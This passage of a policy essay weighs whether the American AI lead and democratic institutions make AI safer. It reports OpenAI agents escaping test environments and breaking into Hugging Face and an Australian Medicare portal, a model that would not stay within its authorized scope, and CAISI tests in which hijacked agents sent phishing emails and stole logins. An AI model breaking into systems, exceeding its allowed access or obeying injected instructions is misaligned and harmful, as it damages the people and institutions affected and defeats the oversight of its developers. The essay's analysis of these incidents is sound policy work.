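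The rule is easy to apply to other ratios, and estimates of the compute ratio vary. In an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis, cited by the online law and security journal Just Security, the United States had 74 percent of the world's high-end AI compute and China had 14 percent, a ratio of just over 5 to 1. A Forethought analysis from October 2026 uses 9 to 1. Some of the difference comes from what people count, such as rented chips, and from whether they compare whole countries or only the leading developers.

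| American compute for each unit of Chinese compute | Lead that compute alone would produce | Part of it that copying must cancel, if the real lead is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 8 months | 1 month |
| 9 | 10 months | 3 months |
| 16 | 13 months | 6 months |

Distillation looks enormously important if the ratio is 16, but the Federal Reserve's ratio leaves hardly anything for it to explain. The DeepSeek experiments give IFP's estimate of distillation some separate support, though ChinaTalk calls such evidence scarce. Hindustan Times reports that Saif Khan, an AI policy researcher, also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. He has written for IFP on pacing, however, so his estimate may not be independent.

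The rule also provides a check on Anthropic's hopes. A study the company cites found that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute if it tightened its controls. That would give it a lead of about 11 months, even with no distillation. A 24-month lead would require more than 160 times China's compute. Anthropic would reply that a compute advantage compounds, because a company with more compute can run more experiments and find better methods, and because AI systems increasingly do the research. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* also gives a higher estimate than IFP, equating ten times the compute with one to two years. Even so, 12 months seems a much safer guess than 24.

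### How fast each side does research

In a Forethought analysis, *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) compares how fast the two countries can do research, which bears more directly on pacing. Parrack argues that America's real advantage is its compute, not its few months' lead in research. The US has 9 times as much compute as China, but a leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart because America's compute is divided among more large developers. Parrack estimates that this makes the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast when both companies have equally capable AI.

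The advantage shrinks from 3.5 to 1.9 because many experiments make sense only after earlier ones have finished. A company with twice the compute can run twice as many experiments at once, but it doesn't progress twice as fast. In a simple model, research speed grows with compute raised to some power, a, where a = 1 would mean that research runs perfectly in parallel. Since 3.5 to the power of 0.51 is about 1.9, Parrack's figure roughly matches speed growing with the square root of compute.

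| Value of a | Speed of the American company relative to the Chinese one | The same, if the American company halves its research compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.75 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.75 |

Nobody knows the right value of a. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes the assumption that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion however many there already are. If the paper is right, a falls as research efforts grow, and very large companies gain less and less from extra compute. Pacing would then be less of a sacrifice, because a company that gave up compute would lose little speed. It would also mean that the American company never had much of a speed advantage.

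At equal capability, the American company could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with 29 percent of its compute (1 divided by 3.5), whatever the value of a. The other 71 percent would be free for safety, security and serving customers. Parrack also considers a case where the American company uses twice as much compute for research as the Chinese company. That would take 57 percent of the American company's compute, and its research would be about 1.4 times as fast if speed grows with the square root of compute.

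These sums leave out copying, which is a serious omission. If American research runs 1.9 times as fast, the American lead should have been growing steadily, but 80,000 Hours finds China still about six months behind, almost two years after DeepSeek first alarmed American investors. Copying is the obvious candidate to explain the difference. If so, an American company needs most of its speed advantage just to keep its lead from shrinking, and one that slowed its research to the Chinese rate would start losing ground immediately. The loss would probably slow over time, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer.

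Parrack also makes an argument that does not depend on research speed. Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1, and China uses half of its unit for research. If the United States also uses half a unit for research, it has 8.5 units left for putting AI to work, 17 times China's 0.5. This assumes that all the American companies together use no more compute for research than China does. If four of them each used half a unit because they were racing one another, 7 units would remain and the ratio would be 14. Either way, the United States could field far more AI workers than China, in the economy and in defense. This is a good reason to think that the country could safely give up part of its research lead, provided that the AI workers do what people tell them.

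### Two ways to slow down

Governments could limit how much compute companies use for research, or how far they may automate it with AI. Or they could let companies keep building but make them wait and test for longer before each release. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on research would use up a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it, while longer delays before release would probably leave the true gap unchanged and might even widen it.

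The rule from IFP's figures gives a rough estimate of how much limits on compute would shorten the lead. If American companies halved the compute behind their new models, they would lose one doubling, or 3.25 months. If distillation kept recovering 6.5 months, a 6.5-month lead would fall to a little over three months. If it instead kept recovering half of whatever lead compute produced, the lead would fall to about five months. Cutting compute to a quarter would eliminate the lead in the first case and reduce it to about three months in the second. Either cut would shorten the lead only once, as long as compute then grew at the same rate in both countries, whereas a complete halt would shorten it by about a month for every month it lasted.

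A seven-month lead could allow either a large and lasting cut in research compute, perhaps by half, or a complete stop of a few months, but not both.

IFP's own researchers prefer something narrower than a general limit. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose first defining the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies passed it, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. This would use up less of the lead, since most research would continue. The researchers are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, and they worry, among other things, that government would carry it out badly.

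Parrack thinks pacing might lose almost no time, because moving fast also causes delays. He says OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, after its agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this, but we can't tell how much from one company's bad year, and slower companies can have accidents too.

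Delays before release work differently, because Chinese companies can distill only the models they can access. Suppose American companies release their models two months after finishing them, and Chinese models are seven months behind the released ones, or nine months behind the best American models. Now suppose the American companies wait six months longer before releasing them. If Chinese progress depended entirely on American releases, Chinese models would fall to 15 months behind the best American models and stay seven months behind the released ones. If it did not depend on American releases at all, Chinese models would stay nine months behind the best American models but be only one month behind the released ones.

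The truth is presumably somewhere in between. American companies keep their true lead in both cases, although they might lose a lot of customers in the second. ChinaTalk expects them to lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies. If the smaller compute ratios are right and copying matters less than IFP thinks, the outcome would be closer to the second case.

Delaying releases shortens the lead so little because it does not slow the development of more capable AI. It gives people useful time to find out whether a finished model is safe for the public. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a rule about release dates would not have prevented that. To reduce the risk from models that companies are still training and testing, a government has to restrict what companies do internally, which shortens the lead more.

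### Chips, self-accelerating research and theft

All of these calculations assume that America keeps its advantage in compute. China is trying to make its own chips, but according to an analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce 4 percent as much total compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Supply and memory are bigger obstacles than price. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the computing performance of Nvidia's H100 at a third of the price. Chinese chips have been scarcer, however, and China can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need to keep their processors supplied with data. According to 80,000 Hours, Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16 percent of its AI chips in 2026.

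AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expects SMIC, China's main chipmaker, to be still catching up in 2027 and 2028, the years it considers crucial. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Chinese themselves think catching up on chips will take ten years. Chinese chip production is therefore a weak objection to pacing for a few months, but a much stronger one to a decade-long slowdown. In the near term, America's lead in compute depends more on US policy. The United States approved sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to China in January 2026, but Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off. If American chips supply most of China's compute, US policy can widen or narrow the lead within a year or two.

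If AI systems take over AI research, the past relationship between compute and the pace of AI progress may no longer hold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how slower growth in compute would delay AI progress. It explicitly assumes that compute is the bottleneck and that software improvements alone can't set off runaway progress, so its forecasts hold only while that is true. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes two opposing forces. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, but each improvement is harder to find than the last because researchers find the easy ones first. Progress becomes runaway only if the first force is stronger.

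Suppose automation made research ten times as fast. A company that automated its research six months before its rival would make five years of progress, at today's pace, before the rival began. But if it stopped while the rival automated, the rival could make up six months of progress at today's pace in under three weeks. A month of lead would matter far more than it does now. Slowing down would sacrifice much more progress, although Forethought's earlier note on merging projects suggested that time for safety may also be most valuable then.

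Compute would still matter in such a period, since AI systems that do research need chips to run on, but it might not determine the outcome alone. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much compute past advances in method required. Developing the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or less than six days at full speed on hardware that could perform 85 trillion a second. If future advances need as little compute, limits on compute will slow research less than governments intend, and a shortage of chips will hold Chinese researchers back less than Americans expect. But researchers can't tell in advance which small experiments will matter, so a company that can run more of them keeps some advantage.

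The theft of a model's weights, as in Aschenbrenner's scenario, could make the estimates irrelevant, whether the lead was seven months or 24. Parrack agrees, and calls the American lead functionally illusory if China can close most of the gap overnight. Citing a 2024 RAND study, he says that frontier developers are not on track to protect themselves against a hostile state and would probably need help. He sees this as a reason for pacing, since a slower pace would give them time to improve their security.

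If China stole the weights of the leading American model, it would still have to do its own research to build the next one. With a ninth of the compute, it could also run far fewer copies than the United States. But the United States would lose its lead in capability, and would then have no months left to give up for safety, including any it had been saving for a more dangerous period.

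## Do democratic institutions make AI developers more careful?

A developer can use its lead however it likes, so a lead helps with safety only if somebody makes developers careful. According to the institutions argument, a democracy can do this much better than a dictatorship. Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state who directs the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford, made this case on a Stanford Engineering podcast, *The future of emerging technologies*. She accepts that mistakes will happen with AI and other new technologies, and would rather they happened in a democracy, "where we will have congressional hearings" and investigative reporting. She expects China to hide its mistakes and lie about them, as she says it did with Covid.

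Rice has made the claim several times. In February 2025 she told Fox News that a democracy had to win the AI race (Coggins, *America must win AI race against 'great competitor' China, Condoleezza Rice warns*, 2025). Funds Society reported her saying that she wants an open society to develop AI because nobody will ever be able to predict all the problems it will create.

On the podcast, Rice also gave this argument as one of her reasons for favoring light regulation. If hearings and reporters will catch mistakes, a government has less need for rules to prevent them. She is relying on correction after a failure, whereas Amodei's proposed testing law aims at prevention. Democracies have a much better record of correction, and whether that is good enough for AI depends on what the first serious failure is like.

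### How outsiders put pressure on a company

News reports about a dangerous product can drive away its maker's customers and investors, so a company that expects such coverage has a reason to remove the danger first. Reporters can't see inside an AI company, so they depend on whistleblowers who work there to tell them about hazards. Courts can make a company pay for harm and hand over documents, though usually only after someone has suffered a legally recognized loss. Legislatures can question executives and pass laws based on what they learn. Independent researchers can test a product without having the maker's stake in the result, but only if the maker gives them access. Public rules, such as mandatory tests, apply to every company and can take effect before anyone is harmed.

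Most of these checks depend on at least one of the others. Legislators seldom hold hearings about a hazard until a reporter or employee has described it, and inspectors can enforce only the rules a legislature has passed.

Dictatorships also have courts, inspectors and safety rules, but they lack people who are free to embarrass the government. The argument is therefore strongest for dangers that a government has caused, ignored or tried to hide, and weaker for dangers inside a private company when the government doesn't know about them.

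### Famines, reactors and aircraft

The best-known evidence that openness prevents disasters comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. Ministers who face elections and hostile newspapers have a strong reason to stop a famine, and the newspapers tell them where people are going hungry. China's famine of 1958 to 1961 killed close to 30 million people by the estimate Sen used. No Chinese newspaper could attack the policies behind it, and local officials exaggerated harvests so much that the government believed it had 100 million tons more grain than it did.

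Sen's argument is about prevention, so it supports more than Rice claims. But Sen also thought famines were easy to prevent once a government made a serious effort, and nobody can say this about misaligned AI. *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), which he wrote with Jean Drèze, describes a second limit. India's free press stopped famines but did far less about ordinary undernourishment and disease, which seldom made the news. Drèze and Sen estimated that India's death rate in normal times, which was higher than China's, caused more extra deaths every eight years than China's famine had. Newspapers and elections work best on harms that are sudden and easy to see, and a flaw in an AI model is neither until it causes an accident.

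Nuclear power is a closer comparison, because the hazard is technical. The control rods in the Soviet reactors at Chernobyl could briefly increase a reactor's power when operators inserted them to shut it down. Engineers had noticed this at another plant in 1983, but the instructions at Chernobyl did not explain the danger to the operators on duty during the accident on April 26, 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of April 28, after workers at a Swedish plant had detected the fallout.

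The United States handled its own accident much better, although it had missed a good opportunity to prevent it. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open, operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. A presidential commission published its findings seven months later, and the industry set up a body to inspect plants and share lessons. No American power reactor has melted down since. But the commission also found that the same kind of valve had stuck at an Ohio plant in September 1977, and that operators there had made the same mistake. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had urged it to warn the other plants, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island.

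Companies in democracies can conceal dangers too, and regulators can knowingly tolerate them. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, about this software. The FAA had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing's own employees. After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix the planes might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let them keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. A second plane crashed in March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. China grounded the model the next day, two days before the United States did.

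Congress and the press then established in detail what had gone wrong, as Rice would expect. But a free press, elected legislators and an experienced regulator were all in place before the first crash, and they did not make Boeing careful enough.

Rice's own example also supports her argument less than she suggests. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues about the new disease, which supports what she says about China. The danger was public knowledge in the United States by the end of that month, much sooner than it would have been in a closed country. But the government was still slow to act on it and provide tests, and more than a million Americans died of Covid.

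### When nobody can correct the first failure

A society can correct its mistakes when it survives its first accident and can learn from it. Suppose a technology has a 20 percent chance of a serious accident each year. After its first accident, an open society finds the fault and cuts the yearly chance to 1 percent, while a closed society hides the accident and changes nothing. Over 20 years, the open society can expect about 1.1 accidents, less than a third of the four the closed society can expect.

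Suppose the first accident is one from which nobody recovers. Each society has a 99 percent chance of suffering it within the 20 years (1 − 0.8²⁰), because the open society never gets to use what it would have learned. Only a lower risk at the start would help. If the yearly chance were 1 percent from the beginning, the risk over the 20 years would be 18 percent.

The numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend on them. If a loss of control over AI were irreversible, a congressional hearing afterwards would be useless, and Congress might not be able to hold one. Rice's argument covers mistakes that the country can still investigate, which probably include most AI failures but may not include the worst ones.

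Her argument can still apply to irreversible failures if smaller ones come first and share their cause. The stuck valve in Ohio was a warning of this kind. A good system for reporting AI incidents might find a fault while its consequences are still minor, which would make a country safer even against a disaster that can happen only once. For this to work, somebody has to notice the small failure and report it, and developers have to fix its cause, not just suppress the behavior they saw, before they build a system that could cause the large failure. Democracies are well placed to report problems, but engineers still have to work out how to fix them.

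### From Hugging Face to Canberra

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. No American institution had prevented the break-in, but much of what followed was close to Rice's description. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. On September 9 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, accused OpenAI of redacting important details and recklessly continuing its tests after detecting the behavior. Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that he sent the company 16 questions to answer by October 1. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta also reported testing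 incidents.

These reports revealed harm after it had happened. OpenAI chose to bring in METR, so the company deserves some of the credit for that investigation. Democratic government also helped, since METR could publish its findings and a senator from the president's party could criticize one of the country's most important companies. But METR had no legal right to investigate without OpenAI's consent.

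The publicity also led to further discoveries. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched its records for similar incidents and found that an unreleased model had broken into Australian government websites, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The model had been researching medical spending, and one of the sites was a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records, but the model had retrieved unpublished government data.

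Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) gives the date of the public announcement.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | An OpenAI agent breaks into the Medicare statistics portal | 0 |
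| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff at the agency responsible first see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
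| September 24 | Australia announces the breach | 97 |

Australia's institutions, including its free press, could not respond to the breach for the first 83 days because they did not know about it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on October 6 that the company had wanted to understand the facts before it contacted anyone. He apologized and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

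OpenAI was responsible for the 29-day delay between recording the breach and sending the email, which a law could have shortened. A bill in the US House, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* adds that Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours. But the seven-day deadline starts only when the company discovers the incident, so it would not have shortened the first 54 days.

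The Australian government was also slow, and some of its officials did not want the news out before they were ready. The security chief of the agency responsible for Medicare told a minister's office that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without the government's consent. His agency rated the incident "low impact." The public knows this because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the documents and the minister released almost 100 pages of them on November 23. In this case an open parliament exposed the government's own conduct, which is where the argument for democratic institutions should be strongest.

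OpenAI says it has since changed its behavior. Kwon told the hearing that the share of its computing power used to improve alignment had "substantially increased," to a "low double-digit percentage." The company also says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for further incidents, and it has notified more than 100 organizations. This is good evidence that exposure can make a developer more careful, but it would be stronger if outsiders could check the figures, since OpenAI reportedly broke an earlier promise to dedicate computing power to alignment.

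Australian policy changed even more. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reports that, before the breach, the government had dropped a plan for mandatory controls on high-risk AI. It had also given its new AI Safety Institute no enforcement powers. On November 10 the government announced that it would make frontier developers accept independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, under a new regulator able to impose "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) cautions that there is no draft law or starting date yet. Information Age expects the government to introduce legislation in 2027.

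This is how Sen's argument works. The harm became visible, it affected an institution that Australians value, and ministers responded within two months. The rules would cover every frontier company operating in Australia, so American developers would have to obey them or leave. A parliamentary committee has since proposed evaluators with "employee-like access" to the laboratories. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) notes that companies training their models abroad might satisfy this through a network of national AI safety institutes. The committee would also stop regulators from using certain compulsory incident reports to penalize the companies that file them, which would remove one reason to withhold information. But Australia can't inspect a laboratory in San Francisco without help, and it is a fairly small market for an American company to lose.

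### Employees who speak up

Employees can reveal a danger before it harms anyone, so their warnings may be more useful than an investigation afterwards. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter demanding the right to warn about advanced AI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them because it protects people who report illegal conduct, and the risks that worried them were not illegal.

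One of the 13, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on it. The coverage protected him, but few employees can count on getting that much, and most would probably not risk $2 million in the hope of it.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, publicly said Coxon was right. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reported that the response from legislators was broader than to earlier warnings and included some Republicans. Within days senators were discussing the matter on television, prompted by the opinions of two insiders rather than by a leaked document.

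A few weeks later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said that the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations. On October 8 the three published a letter saying their former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

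OpenAI denied this the next day. In a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that an investigation found the researchers had broken rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising concerns. It also said it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors. Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Other employees don't know either, and they have to decide whether to cooperate with the next outside investigation.

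A whistleblower law could at least put such a dispute before someone with the power to examine the evidence. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, includes some protection, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed it. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, but not an engineer who comes across a problem during other work. A bipartisan federal bill that would protect a much wider group has been before Congress since May 2025. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it quickly in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

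### What companies decided for themselves

In the clearest case of prevention in 2026, a company acted without an order from a regulator. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. If the model was as unreliable as this suggests, shelving it probably prevented some harm to the public. OpenAI was facing inquiries in two countries at the time, so public pressure may well have affected the decision, but the available evidence doesn't show how much.

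By contrast, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the February 2026 change, the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The press revealed the change immediately, but no institution could prevent it because the promise was voluntary. Anthropic's new position fits the time argument fairly well, since it makes a pause depend on having a lead. It also suggests that a company regarded as unusually careful does not think it can risk being cautious alone, even in a democracy.

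### Rules that bind every company

Some American states have passed laws on frontier AI safety. California requires the largest frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. This is progress, but the law counts a loss of control as reportable only if it kills or injures someone, which leaves out small failures that could warn of a larger one. A breach like the Australian one would probably not qualify on that ground. In September 2026, California also became the first state to set rules for how independent auditors evaluate AI products. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. It applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe.

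Laws in California and the EU did not keep OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. Perhaps they made companies more cautious in less visible ways, since outsiders can compare a company's published plans with what it later does, but it is too early to measure this.

The federal government has mostly resisted such rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered several agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered "onerous." *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that his administration justified the order partly by the need to compete with China. On September 14, 2026, after the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He also suggested that he would not sign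 a bill with new AI rules, because the government already had the powers it needed.

An elected president took these positions openly, and voters could judge him for them. This is how democracy is meant to work, but it does not reliably produce caution, because policy depends on what the people in office want, within limits that courts, legislators and voters set.

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee. The controls are supposed to stop models from entering other systems in unintended ways, so the accord responds directly to the summer's incidents. Trump called the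 accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and no standard testing method.

Under the accord, each company arranges its own audit. The 737 MAX is a reason to worry about this, because Boeing did much of the checking on its own plane. The accord may still change what companies do, even though nobody can enforce it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories met administration officials on December 3 and agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Their board committees are to meet by January 31, 2027. So far these are only deadlines, and a company that misses one will face no penalty except embarrassment.

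Congress has held hearings and written bills but has not passed a general law on frontier AI safety. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In the Senate, leading members of both parties were discussing whether to make developers prove that they take reasonable precautions. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Business Standard, 2026) quotes the Republican leader, John Thune, as saying that Congress could do this without harming America's position in the race. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that by October 1 a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat.

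Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and in one exit poll 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers. It is hard to know how many of these voters were thinking about alignment. They may have been objecting to large buildings nearby that use a lot of electricity. As with hunger in India, elections may push politicians to do much more about harms that voters notice than about harms they don't.

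Even so, the new majority could matter a great deal for safety. The most relevant House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which would require the strongest developers to report incidents and submit to outside review. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to add audits for AI systems that help build their successors, and to override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. These audits could catch a problem before release, so they would do more to prevent an irreversible failure than a hearing could.

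Trump can veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted.

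## Do American developers take more safety measures than Chinese ones?

If the institutions argument is right, American developers should take more precautions than Chinese ones, because China's government tolerates neither a hostile press nor a rival party. Most published comparisons favor the Americans, but they mainly cover protection against misuse and openness about testing, which outsiders can check more easily than alignment or control. The gap between the best and worst American companies is also larger than the gap between the two countries' averages.

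### Requests that a model should refuse

The most widely quoted comparison comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the results, published in September 2025, for three DeepSeek models and four American ones. The testers used a common *jailbreak*, a way of phrasing a request that gets a model to answer when it was trained to refuse. DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the three, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

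CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker slips an AI agent malicious instructions to divert it from its user's task. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole their users' login details.

CAISI works under political instructions. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates." The test set-up may also have made DeepSeek look worse. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights on its own machines, not through the developers' services. CAISI can't have done this with GPT-5 or Claude Opus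 4, whose weights are secret, but it presumably did with the DeepSeek models. If so, they ran without any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service, while at least some of the American models kept theirs.

But those filters don't seem to help much. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that staff at the China Media Project, a research group, easily got DeepSeek-R1 to give accurate instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives. DeepSeek says a "risk control system" deals with the problem, but the group got discouraging results on the company's own website, where that system was presumably running. A trick that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier worked on Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max. OpenAI had long since fixed that weakness, and it closed the group's accounts after one such prompt.

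Anthropic says the pattern has continued. It cites an independent assessment from April 2026, in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did.

These tests all measure protection against misuse, and a model can do badly on them without being hard to control. A perfectly obedient model would comply with every malicious request but would also stop whenever anybody told it to. A model that refused every malicious request might still hide its mistakes from its developers or work around its restrictions. OpenAI made three of the four American models in CAISI's comparison, and ten months later its agents broke into Hugging Face.

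Jailbreak tests give a little evidence about alignment, since they show whether a developer can train a behavior that persists when people try to break it. Hijacking tests are more relevant to control, because a hijacked agent follows an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. But neither kind of test shows what a model will do when nobody is attacking it.

### What companies publish about their own tests

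To assess dangers other than misuse, outsiders depend mostly on what developers publish. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, later examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of those 31 had results available by the day of release.

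The percentage may understate how much testing Chinese companies do. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis did not extend a main model's results to its other sizes and versions. A company that tested its best model thoroughly and then released nine smaller versions without publishing separate results would therefore score 10 percent. SemiAnalysis also counted only published results for particular models, so it excluded DeepSeek's general statement that it evaluates its models for safety and attacks them to find weaknesses. SemiAnalysis cautioned that companies may have run tests privately, and it gave no comparable figure for American companies.

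Another of its findings is more useful because it concerns only the strongest models. No major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public test results covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major releases. This is probably the clearest control-related difference between the two countries.

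### Nine companies, graded

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades companies from both countries. Seven experts, one of them based in Beijing, judged nine companies in six areas, using evidence the institute had gathered up to June 3. The institute averaged their grades into a score from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The area closest to this question is "existential safety", which covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, its controls on models it uses internally, and its research on alignment and control.

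| Company | Home country | Overall score | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company) | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | F |
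| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

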